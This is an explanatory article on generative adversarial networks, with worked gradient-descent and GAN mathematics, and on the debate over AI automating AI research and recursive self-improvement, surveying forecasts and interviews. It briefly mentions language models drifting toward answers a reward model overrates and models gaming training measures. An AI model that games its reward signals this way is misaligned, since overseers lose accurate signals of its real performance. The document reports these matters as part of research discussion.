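# Generative Adversarial Networks, AI-Designed Networks and the Pace of AI Progress

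## How one neural network can improve another

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures of faces. The discriminator estimates whether a picture is a real photograph or the generator's output. As the discriminator gets better at telling them apart, the generator has to produce more realistic pictures to pass as real. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced the method in June 2014.

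GANs are an early example of using one neural network to improve another, a practice that has since spread throughout the field. AI systems now score other systems' answers, write their training data, play games against them and write much of the code used to build them. People disagree about how much this speeds up AI progress, partly because of the evidence and partly because they use "progress" and "self-improvement" to mean different things. Understanding what happens when a network trains makes the confusion over terms easier to resolve.

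### Weights, loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is also a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. It repeats this through many layers to produce an answer. Large language models have billions of weights, which start out random. Training repeatedly adjusts them to make the answers slightly less wrong.

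The loss is a single number that measures how wrong a network's output is. Gradient descent is the standard way to lower it. For every weight, the computer works out how fast the loss would change if that weight rose a little. Together, these rates make up the gradient. The computer then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

The smallest possible case has one weight, w, and an output of w times the input x. Suppose the training data hold one example, with input 2 and correct answer 6, and w starts at 1. The output is 2, which is 4 too low. With the squared error as the loss,

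L = (wx − y)² = (2 − 6)² = 16.

The slope of the loss with respect to w is

dL/dw = 2x(wx − y) = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16.

A negative slope means that raising w lowers the loss. The size of the increase depends on the learning rate, which the engineer picks. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8. The output is now 3.6, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. Another step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3, where the loss is zero. With a learning rate of 0.3, the first step would have raised w to 5.8 and the loss from 16 to 31.36.

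Training changed only w. A person chose everything else: the example and its correct answer, the squared error as the loss, the form of the function and the learning rate. Weston and Foerster (2025) point out in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that for most of the field's history, algorithms searched for good weights while people fixed the data, the objective, the architecture (the network's structure) and the code. Another network can make any of those human choices instead.

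### Opponent, judge, teacher, designer

In a GAN, the generator's loss comes from an opponent, the discriminator, instead of the squared error used above. The loss is high when the discriminator rates the generator's pictures as probable fakes, and the gradient runs back through the discriminator to the generator's weights. In self-play, a network's opponent is a copy of itself. AlphaZero, a board-game program from the AI company DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go this way. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, also applies the term "self-play" to a language model that sets problems for itself and then trains on solving them.

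A judge is useful where nobody can write down the loss, for example because there is no formula for how helpful an answer is. Engineers train a reward model to score answers, often using people's choices between pairs of answers, and then adjust a language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The reward model can overrate some answers, and the language model can then drift towards them. A verifier, which checks answers by a fixed rule such as running code against tests, leaves less room for this. Chen and colleagues find that training a model on its own output works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they can't.

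Teachers supply the correct answers, such as the 6 in the example above. In distillation, a small student network trains to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher network. The student gains much of the teacher's ability but costs less to run. A teacher can also write a whole training set. In Self-Instruct, a language model writes both the instructions and the responses that it then trains on. According to Weston and Foerster, generated data and language-model judges are now standard in building leading models.

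The designer chooses the remaining parts, which are the network's structure, the loss, the update rule and the code. Neural architecture search automates the search for a good structure within a set of possibilities that people define. AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, can explore a wider range of designs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose and revise programs, found faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

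AlphaZero plays against itself, and *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also describes it as a case of distillation. The network suggests moves, a search looks ahead and finds better ones, and the network trains on what the search found. The network is both teacher and student, and the teacher is better because it has extra computing time to search.

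### Better weights and better methods

Later research becomes more productive when methods improve, not just the weights of one network. Training AlphaZero produces a very strong Go player, whose weights are of no use to someone who wants to build a translation system. But other people can apply its method, self-play plus search, to future networks. Similarly, a learning rule that halves the number of training steps reduces the computation needed for every later run that uses it.

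*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, calls a change "meta-level" if it alters the improvement mechanism itself and stays in place for later rounds. The mechanism includes, for example, the objective, the update rule and the way the system selects among candidates. An ordinary GAN does not qualify. Its discriminator changes constantly, and the generator's loss changes with it, but this is how GANs are designed to work, and a new GAN starts from the same method.

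Weston and Foerster sort the field by what the AI system itself gets to change:

| Kind of improvement | Weights | Training data | Objective | Architecture | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Self-play and self-made tasks | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Self-evaluation and self-reward | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Architecture search, automated research | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
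| Recursive self-improvement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A language model's weights can affect later AI research because the model can produce research methods. A better-trained model may write better research code, for example, whereas a better-trained Go network does nothing for AI research. This is why the debate about faster AI progress has moved from GANs to agents.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish improvement through designs from improvement through data. By data they mean anything one generation of AI produces that the next can reuse or train on, such as proofs, software tools or worked solutions. Data can greatly improve a system whose design stays fixed, but the gains tend to level off. They cite AlphaZero as an example of both.

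A system can improve methods without getting better at improving them. An architecture search, for example, may find an excellent network and be no better at searching afterwards. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy based on this distinction. Architecture search counts as "weak" self-improvement, which works within a fixed framework and has diminishing returns. In "strong" self-improvement, the system's ability to make improvements must also improve, and the paper finds no deployed system that convincingly meets this requirement.

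### Three meanings of "faster"

Faster AI progress most visibly means that models gain more capability each year. One measure of capability is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by the AI company Anthropic, puts the time horizon for software tasks at about four minutes for Anthropic's best model of March 2024 and twelve hours for a model two years later.

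A rise like that can come from better ideas or from more money spent on compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on models. Companies have been buying far more of it. Algorithmic progress, the second sense of "faster", means getting the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network from 2012, has fallen about threefold a year.

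They also combine three sources of growth. Each year, better hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms contribute a factor of 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 45% of that growth. The share rises to about 58% with a newer estimate they cite, in which algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year. They leave open how much a tenfold rise in effective compute would increase capability.

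The third sense is more research output per person. This is the easiest for AI companies to measure internally, and their figures are large. Anthropic says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. This second figure measures input, and agents can spend many hours on work that leads nowhere.

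Output per person can rise sharply while the yearly gain in capability barely changes, because the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose that writing code takes half the time of a research project and AI makes it eight times as fast. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 of its former time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than its counts of code and experiments, and names compute as one of the limits.

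The measures can also diverge in other ways. If a company triples its chip budget and trains a bigger model with last year's method, it will show more capability per year without any algorithmic progress. A company that finds a more efficient method may use the savings to serve its existing model more cheaply, which raises capability per unit of compute without advancing the frontier. Anyone who claims that AI has made AI research several times faster therefore needs to specify which quantity went up.

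### What counts as recursive self-improvement

If an AI improves the methods for building AI, those methods might produce an AI that is better at improving them further. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system creating a better AI system, which creates an even better one, and so on. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the idea through some sixty years of writing, beginning with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

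The definitions do not specify how much of the work people may still be doing. In June 2026, two leading companies gave different answers. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) applies it to AI development that is "itself accelerated by AI", and says that early signs are already here. Both statements can be true, because the companies define the term differently.

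The term is used loosely, even in discussions of a single company. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to Anthropic's remark that AI was helping to speed up AI research, which falls well short of Anthropic's own June definition. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI can design its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI labs speeds up at a compounding rate.

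In the loosest sense, using AI to improve AI is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley of University College London points to older examples, evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, which have refined systems through feedback for decades. He thinks an AI that conducts the research for a stronger successor would be much harder to achieve, and he rejects the idea that it will simply emerge.

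Observers disagree less about the facts than about the label. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that several leading labs report AI writing most of their new code, and that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how some observers see such facts as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see people using tools.

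*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes that a process counts as a self-improvement loop if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement in the next. The loop can run through a whole laboratory of people, agents, automated tests and machines, and need not be a single program rewriting itself. A lab could go from AI writing a tenth of its code to AI writing nine tenths and still not meet this criterion, if the resulting models were no more help in building their successors.

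## The main views on whether this speeds up AI progress

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that AI now does part of the work of building AI. Some expect the gains to compound until AI development is far faster than people could manage alone. Others expect a large but steadier speed-up, because people will still choose what to work on. Still others think that computing power, experiments and institutions will determine how fast AI advances, however capable the models become. Many people hold parts of more than one view.

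### Compounding

I. J. Good's 1965 argument is based on defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine would design machines far better than any person could. The argument did not specify how to build the first ultraintelligent machine.

In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would use machine learning to automate three jobs that researchers do by hand: designing network architectures, designing learning algorithms, and creating the tasks and environments in which networks learn. Clune expected learning to replace hand design throughout this process, as it had, for example, with the features used in image recognition. Unlike Good's argument, which started from a machine that already outclassed people, Clune's could start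 from something simple, given enough compute.

Clune also co-authored a much fuller case for this view, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that produces years' worth of advances in months or less. Its other co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concentrates on software because a better model can start work on its successor almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

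In this mechanism, a company's models serve as a research workforce. When models become cheaper to run, the same chips can run more of them, and when they become more capable, each one does better research. Both changes lead to further software improvements, which enlarge the workforce again. Chan and colleagues estimate that if models reach expert level at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing computers could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

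They say that even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this workforce would grow 100-fold over months or years, whereas the population of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. If running costs fall sixfold a year, the faster of the two estimates for algorithmic efficiency given earlier, this growth would take about two and a half years with no new chips.

Older technologies have had feedback loops too, since better chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over a growing share of the whole research process, so that each advance speeds up more of the work behind the next one. They also argue that if there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically, so a vast increase ought to speed it up. This is suggestive, but losing nine researchers out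 of ten could easily slow progress more than a tenfold increase would speed it up, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and wait for the same chips. Chan and colleagues list both problems, and conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence but that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) estimated in *Automating AI Research* that there was at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. His figure for 2027 is 30%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

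Clark thinks AI models could advance themselves because most AI research is routine. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are rare. Most of the time researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. Models are already good at much of this. Clark thinks they can't yet invent radically new ideas, and that progress would be slower without such ideas.

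The 60% therefore refers to whether AI could do the job alone. An AI that took as long as a human team to build its successor would fulfil the forecast without speeding up AI progress. The news site ForkLog reports that if no such system exists by the end of 2028, Clark will suspect that the current approach to AI has a flaw only human invention can fix.

In early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

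Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, but an AI company will use a training recipe that nobody can explain if it produces a better model, so trying thousands of candidates works.

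The comparison is weakest where tests require a lot of compute. A proof checker can definitively show whether a proof is valid, whereas a training recipe that performs best on a small model may fail on a large one. Chan and colleagues consider it unresolved how far small experiments can guide large ones, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

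In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that today's models are worse than people at almost everything and that GPT-6 could not replace his video editor. But he thinks skill at machine-learning research would be enough, because learning methods carry over from one field to another. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for writing text and generating images. He thinks AIs doing this research could make as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

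### Assisted acceleration

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic sketches three possible futures and thinks its evidence points to the middle one. In that future, AI does most of the development work, while people set the research directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic calls this "compounding efficiency gains", which could be confused with the first view because the gains build on one another. The difference is that people remain part of the process and limit its speed.

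Amdahl's law shows how high that limit could be. Anthropic supposes that people keep the single-digit percentage of the work that consists of choosing directions. If that part were 5% and AI did the other 95% instantly, the process would run 1/0.05 = 20 times as fast. If it were 9%, the maximum would be about 11 times. Training and experiments take time, so the real figures would be lower, but progress could still be fast "without running away". On this view, the limit rises only if people work faster or hand over more of the choosing.

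A lot therefore depends on whether models can learn what researchers call taste, the sense of which problems matter and which approaches are dead ends. Anthropic tested a small part of this with 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person's choice or the model's was better. It rated the model's choice as better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

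Anthropic chose those moments because the person had gone wrong, which favoured the models. On another 127 moments, where the person's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The models seem more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for a good researcher. Even the 64% deserves some caution, because the judge was a Claude model. Anthropic suggests that models may eventually learn taste, as they learned to explain why a joke is funny after being bad at it. In that case, assisted acceleration would be a stage on the way to compounding.

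John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, offers a reason to doubt that the next stage is close. Models have helped write their successors' code for years without causing runaway progress. Researchers such as Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, have also tried getting models to train and improve other models. Thickstun told the Associated Press, in a report the Los Angeles Times carried, that these attempts have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

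Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, disagrees in the same article. He thinks AI companies are much closer to big leaps than they were, and that development speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. The historical record from years when models wrote a small fraction of the code gives little guidance about years when they write most of it. At Anthropic, the share of research and development that Claude completes with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August.

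Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that humans might hand over responsibility to AI so gradually that there is no obvious "last" model built by humans. Companies are still setting dates for automation. OpenAI says it has built a research "intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that his company xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of the year, and no later than 2027.

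### Outside limits

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts what he calls the software-only singularity, in which the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed but AI uses them so much more efficiently that perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. He thinks there is too little evidence to be confident in this scenario. In a podcast discussion, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives it a 10–20% chance of happening over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

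Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, took the other side. He thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, and that a large acceleration would probably follow. Present weaknesses, such as the huge amounts of data that models need, would then disappear fairly quickly. Erdil expects those weaknesses to last longer, but he still expects models within a year that can beat any video game on the Steam store and guide a robot to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both agree that even Erdil's odds are high enough to require a serious plan.

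Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises several economic arguments on this side. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI automates only short stretches of the research process. He adds that, because returns diminish, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the one before, and continued acceleration will need exponentially more compute and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last.

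Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Live Science that an AI can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in real settings. The hardware requirement is disputable, because the mechanism Chan and colleagues describe needs only better software that gets more out of existing chips, as it has done for years. The testing requirement is harder to avoid. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that one large training run can take three months or more, and that progress in fields such as biology may depend on slow and costly feedback from experiments.

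The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are well known for arguing that there are limits on AI's effects, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They expect the speed at which people and organisations change to limit AI's effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They think the analysis should begin by asking whether trials can safely become faster.

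Narayanan and Kapoor first set out this outlook in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The title has misled some readers. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still have enormous effects. They use the word to reject treating AI as something like a separate species.

Kapoor and colleagues also have a doubt specific to AI research. Most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use tasks where success is easy to check, and they see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. But Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with the ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop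 of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops usually have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so one acceptance doesn't cancel out the rejections.

### Forecasts of different events

The philosopher Dan Williams offers a useful way to sort these claims. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the belief that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up from the belief that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and both of these from the belief that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each belief combines a direction with a speed, and someone can accept the direction while doubting the speed. The main forecasts also refer to different events:

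| Forecaster | Event | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | AI could build its successor with no human involvement | 2027 | 30% |
| Clark | The same | End of 2028 | Over 60% |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years | Expected |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Expected |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion yields AI better than any human expert | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
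| Erdil | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | 50% (median) |

Clark and Erdil could both be right. If an AI built its own successor in 2028 but took as long as people do, Clark's event would have happened and Erdil's doubts about an explosion would stand.

Forecasts also shifted towards earlier dates in November 2026, when the evaluator METR published its findings on how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the general shift but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50%, though "not so far under".

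### What 25 researchers said in 2025

Most of these forecasters are arguing for a position in public, but Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave anonymity to the 25 researchers they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

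Only two of the researchers interviewed clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But many who thought it possible doubted that it would lead to explosive growth, and 16 of the interviews contained some scepticism about such growth on technical grounds. Fifteen researchers distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since models can already produce many ideas.

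Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher explained the difference by saying that insiders had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Some sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Academics, in turn, work in a culture where talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot.

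The survey is better at showing why people disagree than how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. They found some of the researchers by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and others through recommendations, which favours people who already take the subject seriously. The interviews also predate the advances of 2026. Some participants said the models of the time could do software tasks of one or two hours, while Anthropic's figure for the following spring was twelve hours.

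### Five questions that divide them

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions on which evidence can be found.

1. Can networks supply useful training signals? If models can improve only by learning from people's examples and judgements, people's time limits the loop. Patel points to measures that need no human judge, such as how well a model predicts text kept out of its training data, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, says that the hard part is defining a measure that models can't game and building the data to go with it. Patel replies that training data has improved since 2019 mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data, work that machine-learning researchers do without expertise in other fields.

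2. Does automated design beat human design at equal cost? Clark cites a test in which agents fine-tune small language models. By April 2026 the best agents' models scored 25–28%, against 51% for versions tuned by the staff of AI companies. On a narrower job, speeding up the code that trains a small model, Anthropic's best model achieved a 52-fold gain, where a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. A fair comparison also has to count the compute and salaries that each side used.

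3. What limits research? Compounding requires millions of AI researchers to stay productive while the supply of chips, data and time grows much more slowly. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of Field and colleagues' 25 interviews, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on it mixed.

4. Has AI already caused an acceleration? Naam saw no sign of one in September 2026, whereas METR attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. An acceleration would fit both compounding and assisted acceleration. To tell them apart, researchers would need to see whether the speed-up itself keeps growing as people do less of the work.

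5. Does faster model-building quickly change work? Anthropic, which expects a great deal from AI, says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. It also says that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with the models that already exist. If so, work could change a good deal even if AI progress stopped, simply because most organisations have yet to catch up with what models can do.

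## How a generative adversarial network learns

A GAN is the simplest case for checking whether one network can give another a useful training signal that no person wrote. In the earlier one-weight example, a person supplied the correct answer, 6, and chose the squared error to measure the distance from it. A program that generates pictures of faces has no single correct answer, and the squared error works badly when many different answers are acceptable.

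*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2016), the written version of a talk at a machine-learning conference, describes a network trained to predict the next frame of a video of a moving head by minimising squared error. The head could have moved to any of several slightly different positions, and the network predicted a blurred average of them, with the ears almost gone. Suppose one pixel is black (0) in half of the possible frames and white (1) in the other half. Predicting black or white gives an average squared error of 0.5, while predicting mid-grey gives 0.25. Mid-grey therefore minimises the error, even though the pixel is grey in none of the possible frames.

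### From a list of statistics to a second network

In May 2014 some of Ian Goodfellow's fellow students in Montreal were planning a program that would generate photographs and check them against a list of statistics. Goodfellow told Bauman (2025), in *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs*, that the list started with average pixel brightness, followed by the correlation between every pair of pixels and the product of every three. A picture of only 1,000 pixels has about 166 million triplets, and Goodfellow told the students that their graphics chips did not have enough memory for it.

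Goodfellow suggested having a second neural network learn which features to check, perhaps a thousand of them. The others objected that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the same loop. MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018) reports that he went home from the bar and, working into the early hours, wrote a program that worked the first time. Most of the code already existed. He used an image classifier from an earlier paper as the discriminator, reversed a copy of it to make the generator, and added a little code to carry the learning signal from the discriminator back to the generator. The program produced handwritten digits within two minutes.

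### The game and the algorithm

The generator G turns a random input z into a picture G(z). Without the random input, it could make only one picture, because a network always gives the same output for the same input. For any picture x, the discriminator D estimates the probability D(x) that x is real.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), put the goals of both networks into one formula:

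min over G, max over D of V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real pictures in the first term and over generated pictures in the second. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. V therefore reaches its highest value, zero, if D gives every real picture a 1 and every generated picture a 0. Training adjusts D's weights to raise V and G's weights to lower it. G affects only the second term, which falls when D gives generated pictures a higher probability of being real.

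One round of training goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs and run them through the generator to get a batch of fakes.
2. Draw an equally large batch of real pictures from the training data.
3. Run both batches through the discriminator, compute the gradient of V with respect to its weights, and move those weights a small step in the direction that raises V.
4. Repeat the first three steps k times in total. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest choice.
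5. Draw a fresh batch of random inputs. With the discriminator's weights held still, compute the gradient of the second term with respect to the generator's weights, and move those weights a small step in the direction that lowers it.

Step 3 is the ordinary way to train a classifier, except that nobody has to label the pictures by hand. The program labels each one according to whether it came from the data or the generator.

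In step 5 the discriminator's output is used to train the generator. That output depends on every pixel of the fake, so the computer can work out how D(G(z)) would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels, the output is one number, but its gradient has 784, one for each pixel. The computer can then work out how each of the generator's weights affects each pixel. Goodfellow compares this training to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and receives rewards. The generator gets more information than a reward alone, because it also gets the slope of the reward in every direction.

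This way of training also requires output that can change by small amounts, as when a pixel becomes 1% brighter. Words can't change gradually into other words, so the original method could not generate text. When a reviewer suggested trying it on sentences, Goodfellow and colleagues left that to future work.

Ordinary training searches for weights that make a single loss low. In a GAN, the best weights for each network depend on the current weights of the other, so the solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of weight settings at which neither network can do better by changing only its own weights. This is unusual in machine learning. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Dong, 2026) lists 30 applications of mathematical optimisation, and GANs are the only one under the heading "min-max".

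### What the best discriminator computes

Suppose that the generator stays fixed and the discriminator is flexible enough to give any picture any score. Let p_data(x) be how often the picture x occurs in the real data, and p_g(x) how often the generator makes it. V is then a sum over all possible pictures (or an integral, if pixels can take any value):

V = Σ [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))]

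The discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each picture, so V is highest when every term in the sum is at its own maximum. The slope of one term with respect to D(x) is

p_data(x)/D(x) − p_g(x)/(1 − D(x)).

The slope is zero at the top of the curve, which gives the optimal discriminator:

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

A picture three times as common in the data as in the generator's output gets a score of 0.75, and one equally common in both gets 0.5.

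Dividing D* by 1 − D* gives p_data(x)/p_g(x), the ratio of the two frequencies. The discriminator can estimate this ratio from examples of real and generated data alone, which is useful because nobody can write down the probability of a photograph. Goodfellow regards estimating the ratio this way as the main approximation that sets GANs apart from other generative models. He also points out that the discriminator could just as well be called a teacher, since it passes everything it has learned about the ratio to the generator.

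The next step is to see what the generator minimises when it faces this optimal discriminator. Putting D* into V gives

C(G) = E_data[log(p_data/(p_data + p_g))] + E_g[log(p_g/(p_data + p_g))],

where E_data averages over real pictures and E_g over generated ones. Let m be an equal mixture of the two distributions, so that m = (p_data + p_g)/2 and both denominators equal 2m. Taking the 2 out of each logarithm leaves −log 2 twice, which makes −log 4. What remains is two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. The KL divergence of p from m is the average of log(p/m) over samples from p, and it is zero only if p and m are identical. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the sum of the two, so

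C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data‖m) + KL(p_g‖m) = −log 4 + 2 × JSD.

The JSD can't be negative, and it is zero only when p_g and p_data are the same. The lowest value the generator can reach is therefore −log 4 (about −1.386 with natural logarithms), and it does so only by reproducing the data distribution exactly. The optimal discriminator then gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being real.

### A two-outcome example

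Suppose there are only two possible pictures, A and B. In the real data 80% are A and 20% are B, while the generator makes each of them half the time. The optimal discriminator gives A a score of 0.8/1.3 = 0.615 and B a score of 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. The value of the game is

V = 0.8 log 0.615 + 0.2 log 0.286 + 0.5 log 0.385 + 0.5 log 0.714 ≈ −1.285.

That is 0.101 above the equilibrium value of −1.386. Half the difference, about 0.051, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The divergence would be log 2, about 0.693 nats, if the two distributions did not overlap, so this generator is already fairly close to matching the data.

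Each A the generator makes contributes log(1 − 0.615) = −0.956 to the average in the generator's term of V, and each B contributes log(1 − 0.286) = −0.336. Training adjusts the generator's weights to lower this average, so the generator makes more As and fewer Bs, which brings its output closer to the real data.

If the discriminator never changed, this would go too far. A would always have the lower number, and the generator would keep shifting until it made nothing else. Updating the discriminator prevents this, because the scores change with the generator's output:

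| Generator's share of A | D* for A | D* for B | V | JSD (nats) | Generator's next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.615 | 0.286 | −1.285 | 0.051 | More A |
| 0.7 | 0.533 | 0.400 | −1.373 | 0.007 | More A |
| 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −1.386 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.471 | 0.667 | −1.366 | 0.010 | More B |
| 1.0 | 0.444 | 1.000 | −1.237 | 0.075 | More B |

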